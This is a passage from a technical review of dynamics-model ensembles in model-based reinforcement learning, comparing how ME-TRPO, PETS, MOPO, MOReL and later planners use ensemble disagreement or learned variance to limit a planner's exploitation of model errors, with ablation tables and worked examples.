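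Two other variants support this explanation. One drew the next state from a normal distribution fitted to the five predictions, which also preserves their spread. Kurutach and colleagues group it with random selection as a sound way to avoid overfitting. The other used a single member for each rollout and switched members between rollouts. The policy could still overfit to one or more members, plausibly because an exploit that takes many consecutive steps still yields its full predicted reward whenever the rollout uses the member it exploits.

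With the same five networks, keeping the spread worked better than discarding it. This is the best evidence in the 2018 work that disagreement itself is useful. But random disturbances often make a trained policy more robust whatever their source, and the ablation didn't test a single model with noise of the same average size, unrelated to any disagreement. Without that control, it can't show that the disagreement was large where the models were wrong.

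The results on stopping rules show how much the method depends on fresh data. One variant stopped policy training according to the true return, measured in the real simulator. This was not the best choice, even though no learned rule could have better information. Kurutach and colleagues found it over-cautious because it left too little room for exploration, so the dynamics model was poorly trained. Stopping after a fixed number of updates worked well when that number was tuned to the task, while the 70% rule worked well across tasks without that tuning.

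Overall, ME-TRPO matched the performance of *model-free* methods, which learn from real experience alone, using roughly 100 times less real data. Episodes lasted only 100 steps for four of the six bodies and 200 for Swimmer and Snake, so the rollouts had less time to drift than they would in longer episodes.

### PETS: a cloud of particles for every plan

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), by Chua and colleagues, plans by model predictive control and does not train a policy. Its ensemble has five probabilistic networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample with the loss given earlier, summed over the state variables. Apart from constants, that loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the observed outcome. A wrong prediction therefore increases the loss, and increases it more if the network made the prediction with high confidence.

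To score a candidate action sequence, the program makes P = 20 copies of the current state, called *particles*, and assigns each to a member of the ensemble. The member predicts a mean and a variance for the particle's next state, the program draws a state from that distribution, and the process repeats to the end of the horizon. The score is the predicted reward, averaged over the particles and summed over the steps:

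score = Σ_t (1/P) Σ_p r(s_t^p, a_t)

The cross-entropy method searches for the sequence with the highest score, and the program retrains the ensemble after each trial.

Chua and colleagues describe two ways to assign particles to ensemble members. TS1 assigns each particle a new member at every step, as in ME-TRPO, while TS∞ keeps the same member for the whole rollout. For example, suppose an ensemble has two networks and a runner is moving at 3 metres per second. Network A predicts that the runner will gain 0.1 metres per second at every step of some sequence of 30 actions, and network B predicts that it will lose 0.1. This example ignores the learned variances.

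Under TS∞, half of the particles follow A and finish at 6 metres per second, while the other half follow B and finish at a standstill. Under TS1, each particle's speed follows a random walk in which gains and losses mostly cancel, so nearly two thirds of the particles finish within half a metre per second of the starting speed. The standard deviation of the final speed is 3 metres per second under TS∞ and about 0.55 under TS1.

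TS1 therefore understates the uncertainty if a network's error persists from one step to the next. Schneider's 1997 calculation had the same flaw. Chua and colleagues note that TS∞ fits the assumption that the true dynamics, though unknown, do not change over time. TS∞ also allows the spread of whole rollouts to be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, as the earlier formula does for a single prediction.

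However, the average speed is 3 metres per second at every step under both schemes. Since the runner's reward is its speed minus a cost for effort, a planner that maximizes average reward gives this action sequence the same score either way. In a real ensemble, each prediction depends on the previously predicted state, so the scores will differ somewhat. But the large difference in spread has no direct effect on what PETS chooses.

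### Which parts of PETS mattered

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a seven-joint robot arm, and running with the half-cheetah. On all four, PETS reached the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and eight times fewer than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a more data-efficient model-free method. Each task took under 100,000 time steps, or less than 17 minutes of simulated motion at a hundredth of a second per step. The only method to beat PETS on any task was a planner with a Gaussian process model, which did slightly better on the cart and pole but took too much computation to run on the other three.

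These results are good evidence of sample efficiency but poor evidence of stability, because the learning curves plot the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten runs. If the planner exploited an error in the model at trial 60 and the runner fell over, the curve would stay flat. The ME-TRPO curves show average returns, which can also fall.

The main ablation crossed four types of model with several ways of propagating a state through them. Averaged over the tasks, Chua and colleagues rank the models as follows:

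| Rank | Model | Learned variance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble of probabilistic networks | yes | yes |
| 2 | One probabilistic network | yes | no |
| 3 | Ensemble of deterministic networks | no | yes |
| 4 | One deterministic network | no | no |

The full ensemble did best on every task except the cart and pole, and the single deterministic network did worst. Chua and colleagues describe the single probabilistic network and the deterministic ensemble as close seconds, so the order of those two isn't very important. A single network produces no ensemble disagreement, yet the probabilistic one did at least as well as the deterministic ensemble, so much of the gain over the single deterministic network must have come from something else. One candidate is the loss function, which divides each squared error by the learned variance and so gives less weight to transitions the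 network can't fit, such as a foot striking the ground.

The method of propagation mattered less than the type of model. *Moment matching*, one alternative, replaces the cloud of particles with a single normal distribution after each step. It was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah. The simplest alternative passes on only the mean prediction. Chua and colleagues conclude that the more advanced propagation techniques seem to bring only minor improvements.

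This looks inconsistent with ME-TRPO, where discarding the spread led to overfitting. The results probably differ because ME-TRPO's policy can move further towards the same error with every update, while PETS replans from a real state after each action. No experiment in either paper swapped the planners while keeping the models fixed, so this explanation remains a guess.

Particles did help when Chua and colleagues set the horizon too long. PETS was robust to this, while a planner with a deterministic model performed poorly. Over a long rollout, the particles spread out until their average reward at distant steps hardly depends on the actions being considered. Uncertainty therefore reduces the distant future's influence on the choice of plan, but the planner doesn't penalise a plan for being uncertain.

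Another test added random noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. Probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently than deterministic ones. This is evidence that the learned variance handles aleatoric uncertainty, as it was designed to, but not that it handles errors from missing data.

To compare search methods without any model error, Chua and colleagues also let the planner use the MuJoCo simulator as its model of the half-cheetah. The cross-entropy method, with five rounds of 500 candidates, clearly outperformed random shooting with 2,500. A stronger search is better when the model is exact. If the same search used a learned model with 20 particles and a horizon of 30 steps, it would need 1.5 million one-step predictions to choose a single action, and any of them could contain an error that makes a plan look better than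 it is.

### Learned variance away from the data

Chua and colleagues found that a network's learned variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity on unfamiliar states, where training does not constrain it. If the variance collapses, the particles assigned to that network all follow its mean, however wrong, and if it explodes, they scatter so widely that their average reward is of little use.

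Their remedy is to keep the variance within the range that occurs on the training data. The network outputs the logarithm of the variance, ℓ, and two further steps bound it smoothly:

ℓ ← ℓ_max − softplus(ℓ_max − ℓ)

ℓ ← ℓ_min + softplus(ℓ − ℓ_min)

Here softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. Values well inside the range barely change, while values far outside it end up near the closer bound. Training also adjusts the bounds, with a small penalty that stops them from drifting beyond the range in the data. Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly.

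The bounds remove extreme values, but they do not make the variance informative. Suppose that on the training data the standard deviation of the predicted speed ranges from 0.01 to 0.2 metres per second. For the full-torque action, the network predicts 12 metres per second, but the runner actually falls and stops. The prediction's standard deviation can be at most about 0.2, which puts the truth 60 standard deviations away. It could equally be 0.01, since nothing in training determines where in the range it falls. In PETS, therefore, only the disagreement between the members' means, and not the bounded variance, can indicate that an input is stranger than everything in the dataset.

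### Averaging over members is not caution

PETS does not avoid uncertain plans, even though it has an ensemble and tracks uncertainty. It scores each plan by an average over the ensemble, so a plan to which one member gives an absurdly high score can still be chosen.

Suppose all five members correctly predict a return of 10 for a familiar plan. For another plan, four members predict 0 and one predicts 60, and the true return is 0. The average for the second plan is 12, so the planner chooses it, making no use of the members' strong disagreement. Averaging limits how much a single member's error can contribute, since the 60 adds only 12 to the average, but a large enough error will still make the planner choose a bad plan. A planner that compares thousands of action sequences will tend to find those whose return some member greatly overestimates.

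ME-TRPO also averages while it updates the policy, but its stopping rule is more cautious because it counts how many members predict an improvement, however small or large. In the example, only one member in five predicts a better result from the second plan than from the first, far below the 70% threshold.

An online planner can recover from this lack of caution. PETS tries the second plan, earns 0, and adds the failure to its data. Training on that data then corrects the member that predicted 60. In a simulator, the error wastes one trial, but the same choice could be expensive on a real machine.

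Online correction catches overrated plans but may miss underrated ones, because the planner collects data only on behaviour that the model predicts will do well. *Planning with Exploration* (2020) describes the result as a "dynamics bottleneck", in which a mediocre policy gathers mediocre data that barely improve the model, so the model keeps producing a mediocre policy. A penalty on disagreement could make this worse by steering the planner away from states where new data would improve the model most. For future work, Kurutach and colleagues suggest encouraging the policy to visit states on which the models disagree.

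### Planners that add caution to PETS

A small change to the score can make a planner cautious. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) ranks the particles by predicted reward and averages only the worst half. The method first trains a PETS ensemble in several environments where failure does no harm, such as carts with poles of various lengths, then transfers it to an unfamiliar one, such as a cart with a pole three times as long, so the ensemble's uncertainty is largely about which environment it is in. The paper reports higher rewards and fewer catastrophic failures than the methods it compares against, in tests on the cart and pole, a half-cheetah with a disabled joint, a simulated car and a robotic hand. A second version also trains a network to recognize catastrophic states and subtracts a penalty proportional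 to the predicted probability of reaching one.

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, subtract an explicit uncertainty penalty instead:

score = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − βω

Here ω is the variance of the particles' states, averaged over the horizon and the state variables. The method first divides the variance at each step by its typical value at that depth, because particles always spread out over time and the penalty would otherwise mostly reflect the last few steps. It uses the TS∞ assignment, though ω still includes some aleatoric uncertainty. With β = 0, the method reduces to PETS.

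They tested it on a cart and pole. They recorded random actions, deleted every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side, trained the ensemble, and then kept it fixed. The estimated uncertainty was higher in the deleted region. The penalized planner spent less time there than PETS did but also earned less reward, and β controlled this trade-off. The experiment shows that an ensemble can detect a sharp gap in the data when the state has only four numbers, and that a planner can use this to avoid the gap. But they measured time spent outside the data, not the model's errors there, and a pole leaning at 7 degrees is not dangerous in itself.

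The table below applies these rules to the two plans from the earlier example and to a third plan on which all five members make the same error. In the table, each member simulates four of the 20 particles for the whole rollout. For simplicity, the penalty is one standard deviation of the members' predicted returns.

| | Familiar plan | One optimistic member | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
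| True return | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Average of the worst half | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 10 | −12 | 12 |
| Members that prefer it to the familiar plan | – | 20% | 100% |

Both cautious scores reject the plan with one optimistic member, which PETS would choose. None of the rules rejects the shared error.

Some later versions of PETS treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The planner in *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) penalizes aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not reduce, but rewards epistemic uncertainty to encourage exploration where the model lacks data. A separate term penalizes predicted safety violations, whatever the source of the uncertainty. A planner's score can therefore either reward or penalize disagreement, depending on whether the planner can still collect data and how serious a failure would be.

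In *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) object that PETS mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as it propagates its particles, so environmental noise inflates their spread over long rollouts. Their variant filters aleatoric uncertainty out of the rollout and adds *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, as a further source of epistemic uncertainty. They report better returns than PETS-style methods on simulated tasks and a real robot arm. They designed the change to make long predictions more accurate, not to avoid uncertain plans.

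### What the online results leave open

Ensembles helped in the 2018 experiments. ME-TRPO learned more stably with more models, and both methods needed far less real data than model-free learning. But the experiments did not show that the models disagreed strongly about the plans that exploited them.

An ensemble could have produced the same results in at least three other ways. Averaging several predictions reduces the independent part of their errors, so an ensemble can be more accurate even if its disagreement is never used. Switching randomly between members adds noise to the rollouts, which may discourage fragile behaviour in general. Finally, the real data collected after every round correct errors that the ensemble missed. An error shared by all the members would do no lasting damage in these experiments, because the planner would act on it, fail, and record the failure.

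A direct test would take the plans that the search selected, replay them in the simulator, and compare the model's error with the ensemble's disagreement at each step. Final returns cannot replace this comparison.

### Ensembles in the agents of 2025 and 2026

Probabilistic ensembles remain common where the state is a short list of measurements. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls the architecture "particularly successful". *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains one, but uses a technique called Infoprop to confine rollouts to regions where the model's epistemic uncertainty is sufficiently low. It resembles MOReL more than PETS because it uses uncertainty to decide where the model may be used.

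*Precision at Speed* (2026) controls a hydraulic excavator with the ensemble from PETS but drops the particles. To save computation in real-time control, its planner propagates only the mean prediction, so disagreement within the ensemble affects the rollouts only through the average. This fits the finding of Chua and colleagues that propagation matters less than the model. The paper trains the model on rollouts of several steps to limit the build-up of errors, although Kurutach and colleagues had seen no significant benefit from a multi-step training loss.

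Most of the best-known agents that learn from images do not use a dynamics ensemble. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists the Dreamer series and MuZero among the field's milestones. In their standard forms, Dreamer trains a policy on rollouts from a single learned world model, and MuZero uses a single learned model for its search. The extra computation is probably one reason, since an ensemble of five separate networks takes about five times as much to train as one network.

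TD-MPC2, a leading planner for continuous control, also uses a single dynamics model. It compresses each observation into a list of learned features, predicts how these change over a few steps, and adds a learned estimate of the return after that. The planner can also exploit errors in the *value network* that supplies this estimate. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) keeps one dynamics model but uses several value networks, and its planner takes the lowest of their estimates. Taking the lowest estimate rather than the average makes the planner cautious about long-term value, but it does not address errors in predicting the next state.

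Dynamics ensembles have recently returned to this family of planners. In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) start from BMPC, a descendant of TD-MPC2, and give it four dynamics networks instead of one. They believe it is the first such ensemble in an agent of the MuZero type, where the reward and value networks train on the dynamics model's own predictions and so learn to compensate for its errors. In a separate test on five tasks, adding only the ensemble to BMPC raised the area under the learning curve by 10% with two dynamics networks, 22% with four and 33% with eight. Kurutach and colleagues found a similar pattern with up to 20 models, and the same range of explanations could explain this one. By their own account, Evers, Meo and colleagues' complete method is the most sample-efficient on two standard benchmark suites, and it reaches BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer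 real steps.

The four networks differ only in their initial weights. They train on the same trajectories and share the network that encodes observations, so an error in the encoding affects all four. When the agent chooses actions in the environment, its planner averages the predicted returns over the ensemble, as PETS does.

The agent also periodically replans from stored states and trains its policy to imitate the new plans. It never carries these plans out, so no real data will correct them if they exploit an error. To make the agent more cautious in this step only, Evers and colleagues apply a penalty proportional to the disagreement between return estimates from different combinations of dynamics and value networks. The penalty helped on tasks in which an episode can end early, for example when a humanoid falls. It did not help on other tasks and hurt performance on some, so they switch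 it off for tasks without early endings.

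## Offline experiments: penalizing or forbidding uncertain predictions

In offline reinforcement learning, the program fits its models once to a fixed dataset, and the planner searches against those same models throughout. No new data will correct the errors that the planner exploits, so the policy can keep moving towards them. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) points out that the data also come from a different policy than the one being trained, so the new policy may need predictions where the dataset contains little data.

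This makes offline learning a harder test of an uncertainty estimate. It is also a cleaner test, because fresh data cannot explain a good result. An ensemble's success could still have other explanations, so ablations matter as much here as they did online.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

MOPO takes its training loop from MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019 for online learning. MBPO draws a state from the recorded data, lets the current policy act in the learned model from there for a few steps rather than a whole episode, and stores the simulated transitions in a buffer. These short simulations are usually called *branched rollouts* because each one branches off a real trajectory. The policy then learns from the stored transitions using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the model-free method that PETS was compared with.

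Five steps are too few to show whether a gait works. SAC handles this with a value network, which estimates the return that will follow from a given state and action. An imagined transition only has to supply one reward and one next state, because the value network estimates the return over the rest of the episode from that next state.

Short rollouts give errors little time to build up. If each step enlarged the existing error by 10%, the error would grow by about 60% over five steps, but by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100. Short rollouts also keep most of the model's inputs close to the data, which offers some protection from exploitation without a penalty. But the policy gets no practice in states more than a few steps from the recorded ones, which can cause failures even when the model is perfect (a later section describes the experiments on this).

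Yu and colleagues found that MBPO did surprisingly well offline without any changes. Its average score across 12 D4RL datasets was 23.5, compared with 4.1 for SAC trained only on the recorded data. Only 5% of the transitions in each training batch were real, so the policy learned almost entirely from the model's predictions, and leaving out the real transitions made no significant difference.

### MOPO's penalty is a learned variance

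MOPO trains seven probabilistic networks, each of which predicts the next state and the reward, and keeps the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. At every imagined step, it picks one of the five at random and draws an outcome from that network's predicted distribution. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ · maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Σᵢ is the covariance matrix that network i outputs with its prediction, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Yu and colleagues call the result a standard deviation, although in their notation the entries are variances. The penalty is thus the largest learned variance in the ensemble.

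MOPO's penalty depends only on the networks' learned standard deviations, so it doesn't measure how much their mean predictions disagree. Suppose the five networks predict speeds of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 metres per second for full torque, each with a learned standard deviation of 0.1. They disagree strongly, but the penalty depends only on the 0.1. If instead all five predicted 3 metres per second and one gave a standard deviation of 2, the penalty would be large even though the networks' mean predictions were identical.

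Later texts are often imprecise about this. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that MOPO "relies on disagreement metrics", but a few pages later they give the formula above. The survey by He describes the penalty correctly.

Training fits a network's learned variance to randomness in the data. The MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, so the variance instead comes to match the typical size of the network's own errors on the training data. It can therefore flag events that are hard to predict, such as a foot striking the ground. This is useful near the data, where short rollouts spend most of their time. Away from the data, training leaves the variance arbitrary, so it gives no assurance about full torque, which the dataset does not contain.

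### MOReL's threshold on disagreement

MOReL does use disagreement. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same data and measure the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If four networks predicted speeds of 2, 4, 9 and 10 and agreed about everything else, the result would be 8.

The program computes this quantity for every recorded state-action pair and sets the disagreement threshold at m + βd, where m is the mean and d the standard deviation. Kidambi and colleagues tune β in steps of 5, from zero up to the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the dataset. If the mean is 0.05, the standard deviation 0.02 and the maximum 0.65, β can range from 0 to 30 and the threshold from 0.05 to 0.65. Raising β reduces the number of recorded transitions that count as unknown, from many at β = 0 to none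 at β = 30.

When a rollout exceeds the threshold, it ends and receives one large negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the dataset minus 30, 50, 100 or 200, whichever works best. The theoretical version is harsher and gives the worst possible reward at every step forever.

MOReL's planner is a natural policy gradient method, closely related to TRPO, and it plans over horizons of 400 or 500 steps, whereas MOPO's rollouts on D4RL last one or five steps. These short rollouts do much to keep MOPO's search near the data, while MOReL depends mainly on its disagreement threshold for this.

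### A price or a prohibition

Suppose the runner could reach a faster gait by passing through two unfamiliar steps. MOPO subtracts a penalty of 10 for each, and the model predicts that the new gait will add one point of reward per step for the next 100 steps. Ignoring discounting, switching gaits adds 100 to the return and the penalties remove 20, so the planner switches. In MOReL the rollout ends at the first unfamiliar step, so the return never includes the predicted gain. MOReL therefore misses an improvement if the model is right about the faster gait, but it avoids the fall that MOPO's policy would cause if the runner actually trips during those two steps.

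MOPO's penalty is graded, so a sufficiently exaggerated prediction can outweigh it. MOReL ends a rollout when uncertainty crosses a threshold, so exaggerated predictions about later steps can't affect the score. But a planner can exploit errors below that threshold as easily as in an unguarded model, because MOReL applies no penalty there, while MOPO penalizes every prediction at least slightly.

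Neither paper tests this choice by itself. The two methods also differ in their uncertainty estimates, rollout lengths and planners, so a difference in their scores does not show which treatment of uncertainty is better.

### What MOPO's penalty changed

Yu and colleagues ran their main ablation on two D4RL datasets and on two new tasks that require the policy to go beyond the data. For *halfcheetah-jump*, they trained a half-cheetah to run forward, with speed counting towards the reward only up to 3, and kept all the data from a million steps of training. They then recomputed the rewards with a bonus of 15 times the body's gain in height, so that the best policy would run while jumping. For *ant-angle*, they trained a four-legged ant to run straight ahead, then recomputed the rewards for running at an angle of 30 degrees.

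The table gives average returns and standard deviations. The MBPO rows come from three training runs each, and the others from six.

| Variant | halfcheetah-mixed | walker2d-mixed | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO, learned variance as penalty | 6405.8 ± 35 | 1916.4 ± 611 | 4016.6 ± 144 | 2530.9 ± 137 |
| MOPO, disagreement as penalty | 6448.7 ± 115 | 1923.6 ± 752 | 3577.3 ± 461 | 2256.0 ± 288 |
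| MOPO, true model error as penalty | 6984.0 ± 148 | – | 3818.6 ± 136 | – |
| MOPO, no penalty | 6409.1 ± 429 | 1421.2 ± 359 | −980.8 ± 5625 | 18.6 ± 49 |
| MBPO | 5598.4 ± 1285 | 1021.8 ± 586 | 2971.4 ± 1262 | 13.6 ± 65 |
| MBPO with a single network | 2247.2 ± 581 | 500.3 ± 34 | −68.7 ± 1936 | −720.1 ± 728 |

Ant-angle shows the benefit of a penalty most clearly. Without one, returns stayed close to zero across runs, and either kind of penalty raised them above 2,200. This task also had the longest rollouts in the paper, at 25 steps, so errors had the most steps over which to accumulate.

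On halfcheetah-jump, the penalty added about 1,000 points if the baseline is MBPO, or about 5,000 if it is the row labelled "no penalty". Yu and colleagues describe MBPO as essentially MOPO without the penalty, and they don't explain why it scored nearly 4,000 points more than that row. The "no penalty" runs averaged −980.8 with a standard deviation of 5625, so some must have collapsed while others did far better. One row averages three runs and the other six, so a single collapse could account for much of the gap.

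Yu and colleagues conclude that both penalties do significantly better than none. On halfcheetah-mixed, however, a penalty left the average return unchanged and reduced the spread between runs from 429 to 35. A smaller spread is useful when nobody can test the policy before deployment. The improvement of about 500 points on walker2d-mixed is small compared with the variation between runs and could be due to chance.

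The last two rows show the effect of the ensemble alone. MBPO never uses an uncertainty estimate, but it did much better with an ensemble than with a single network on every task except ant-angle, where both versions failed. On halfcheetah-mixed, the ensemble added more than 3,000 points. As in the online experiments, this gain must have come from more accurate predictions or from the noise of switching between members.

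Learned variance and disagreement worked equally well on the D4RL datasets. On each of the two new tasks, learned variance did about 12% better, a difference of roughly twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not decisive. This advantage did not come from taking the largest variance in the ensemble, since averaging over the members did about as well in a separate comparison on halfcheetah-jump (4166.3, against 4140.6 for the maximum, with three runs each).

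Because the researchers had the simulator, they could also use the model's true prediction error as the penalty, which they intended as an upper bound on what any estimate could achieve. It did 9% better than learned variance on halfcheetah-mixed and 5% worse on halfcheetah-jump. Yu and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that their uncertainty estimate works well. But if the estimate can outperform the true error, the return is a poor measure of how closely the estimate tracks that error. Many different penalties may work well on these tasks. The true error is also not an ideal penalty, because the telescoping lemma shows that an error matters only through its effect on later rewards.

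The new tasks are weaker tests of exploitation because their rollouts used random actions instead of the policy's own. Random actions scored better, and Yu and colleagues suggest that they explore unfamiliar states more widely. But the policy did not steer these rollouts towards the model's errors, so SAC could learn only from errors that random torques happened to reach.

Yu and colleagues then made the ant's task harder by increasing the angle. At 30 degrees, MOPO had beaten the best episode in the data, which earned 2311.9. At 45 degrees it averaged 2571.3, well above the data's mean of 1105.5 but below the best episode's 3168.7. They count this as successful generalization. At 60 degrees it averaged 840.5, almost exactly the data's mean of 846.7, and at 90 degrees it averaged −503.2, compared with 838.8 for the best recorded episode. They conclude that MOPO cannot generalize when the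 task requires states completely outside the data support.

MOPO's theorem allows for this, but if the model is accurate on the collected data, a valid penalty should still leave the learned policy about as good as the one that collected it. At 60 degrees the runs met this standard on average, but their standard deviation was 1103.7, so some must have done far worse than the recorded behaviour, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

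### MOReL's learning curves

Kidambi and colleagues provide better evidence about exploitation because they tracked the true return throughout training. They ran the same planner with and without the pessimistic MDP, using data from partly trained policies for Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker2d and Ant.

The unguarded planner did well at first, often reaching returns comparable to those of the model-free offline methods of the time. But after a few hundred updates on Hopper, Half Cheetah and Walker2d, its true return quickly fell, while MOReL's rose almost steadily and stayed high. More optimization made the unguarded policy worse, as expected if it was exploiting the model's errors. Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but nobody could have known when to stop without access to the real environment.

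They also plotted MOReL's return in the pessimistic MDP against its true return. The two rose together, and the pessimistic return never substantially exceeded the true one, as expected from their theorem if the detector is accurate. Of the results in the two 2020 papers, this one comes closest to checking an uncertainty estimate on the policies a planner actually finds.

Comparing the pessimistic return with the true return is still an indirect check. The pessimistic return includes a large negative reward whenever a rollout ends early, so it would fall below the true return even if the detector stopped rollouts at random. Kidambi and colleagues also chose their settings by running policies in the real environment. A threshold that let the planner exploit the model would probably have produced a poor policy, and they would have rejected it. The curves show that a suitable threshold exists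 for these tasks, but not that someone could find it without testing policies in that environment.

MOReL's results depended heavily on which policy had collected the data. On Hopper, it reached a return of 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy whose own return was about 1,200, but only 2,354 with the same amount of data from a random policy. On Ant, the figures were 3,663 and 1,001. Kidambi and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, since a random policy seldom visits the states that a good policy needs. The pull towards good data that Li and colleagues describe would also produce this pattern.

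### Benchmark scores, and how the settings were chosen

In Yu and colleagues' D4RL results, MOPO has the highest average score on six of the 12 datasets, including all three mixed ones, and beats MBPO on 11. MOPO's overall average is 36.7.

The exception is Hopper's medium-expert dataset. MOPO scored 23.7 there, while MBPO, the same method without a penalty, scored 56.0. *Behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, scored 111.9. MOReL later scored 108.7, so the data were good enough for a model-based planner to do well. If MOPO's uncertainty estimate missed errors, that would explain why it did worse than cloning, but not why it did worse than MBPO. Either the penalty steered the policy away from good behaviour, or the difference is partly luck, since MBPO's score varied by 34.5 between runs.

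MOPO also scored poorly on the medium datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, at 28.0 and 17.8. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these datasets vary too little for the model to generalize well. Model-free methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions did better on these datasets.

Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL on the same 12 datasets, compared with 54.9 for CQL, a model-free method that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions. MOReL outscored MOPO on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets but scored lower on all four Half Cheetah datasets. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the body falls, while Half Cheetah episodes continue, so a strict cut-off on uncertainty may be more useful when one mistake can end the episode.

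But the scores don't establish this, because too much else differs. Kidambi and colleagues gave their planner the true reward function and added the velocity of the body's centre of mass to the state so that the reward could be computed from it. Benechehab and colleagues give this as one reason published scores are hard to compare, and add that the MOPO and MOReL results come from different versions of the D4RL datasets.

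Both groups also tuned their methods on true returns. Yu and colleagues tried rollout lengths of 1 and 5 and penalty weights of 1 and 5 on all but two datasets, where they used other weights, and reported the combination with the best final performance. Someone with only a dataset could not tune this way. The scores therefore show what an uncertainty penalty can achieve with a well-chosen λ. Lu and colleagues later re-tuned MOPO and showed how much that choice matters, as the next section describes.

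### Replacing the ensemble with another density model

If MOPO's penalty is a learned variance, it should be possible to do without the ensemble, given one network whose variance is accurate enough. Benechehab and colleagues tested this on Hopper. An ordinary probabilistic network predicts all the numbers in the next state independently, given the current state and action. Their alternative is *autoregressive*, which means that it predicts the numbers one at a time and uses those already predicted as inputs for the rest:

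p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′₁ | s, a) · p(s′₂ | s′₁, s, a) · p(s′₃ | s′₁, s′₂, s, a) · …

An autoregressive network, which predicts each number using the ones it has already predicted, helps when the numbers depend on one another, as a joint's angle and its rate of change do. The researchers trained MOPO policies with one autoregressive network, one ordinary network, or an ensemble of ordinary networks. The single networks used their own learned standard deviation as the penalty. For the ensemble, the researchers could choose whichever of three penalties worked best: MOPO's, MOReL's largest pairwise difference, or the standard deviation of the combined prediction.

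Benechehab and colleagues first tested the models on held-out recordings, to see whether the spread of true outcomes matched the predicted distributions. On the medium dataset, their measure of miscalibration, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.056 for the autoregressive network, 0.117 for the ordinary one and 0.233 for the ensemble. The ensemble's predicted distributions were too broad. They suggest this happened because each member's variance was already about right before the members' disagreement was added.

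The table compares the resulting D4RL scores on Hopper with published ones. COMBO is a 2021 successor to MOPO and MOReL.

| Hopper dataset | Autoregressive network | Ordinary network | Ensemble | Original MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 31.3 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| medium | 67.0 | 33.1 | 14.1 | 28.0 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 29.0 |
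| medium-replay | 70.6 | 33.2 | 29.0 | 67.5 | 93.6 | 73.1 | 11.8 |
| medium-expert | 64.2 | – | 32.1 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.1 | 111.9 |

The autoregressive network matched the ensemble on random data and scored at least twice as high on the other three datasets. According to Benechehab and colleagues, a Hopper that simply stands still scores about 30, so the ensemble's policies never did much better than standing still. The single ordinary network did about as well as the ensemble overall. In Yu and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, removing the ensemble greatly reduced performance, but they removed it from MBPO, which has no penalty to compensate.

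These results warrant caution because the experiment covers one body with three training runs per model, and Benechehab and colleagues say that the scores depend on a couple of lucky runs. Their ensemble is supposed to match MOPO's except in network details, but it scored 29.0 on medium-replay data where the original scored 67.5, and 32.0 on random data where the original scored 11.7. Differences in implementation and datasets can therefore affect scores as much as the choice of model does. They also kept the policy with the highest true return from each training run. This is fair to all three models, but it would hide a late decline like the one Kidambi and colleagues saw in their unguarded planner, which an uncertainty penalty is meant to prevent.

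Benechehab and colleagues also report that ranking the models by calibration on the medium dataset gave the same order as ranking them by final score. With three kinds of model, that would happen by chance one time in six. All the calibration tests used recorded data, not the states and actions that a policy chose. The results support the view that an ensemble isn't necessary for a useful penalty, but they give little evidence of how either kind of model behaves under search.

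The autoregressive network was much worse at long predictions. On random data, it explained about 50% of the variance in the true states ten steps ahead, compared with 94% for the ensemble, yet policies trained with the two models scored almost the same. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that only one-step errors matter for SAC, because it learns from single transitions. The result may not apply to MOReL, whose planner uses rollouts of several hundred steps.

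### Successors that drop the uncertainty estimate

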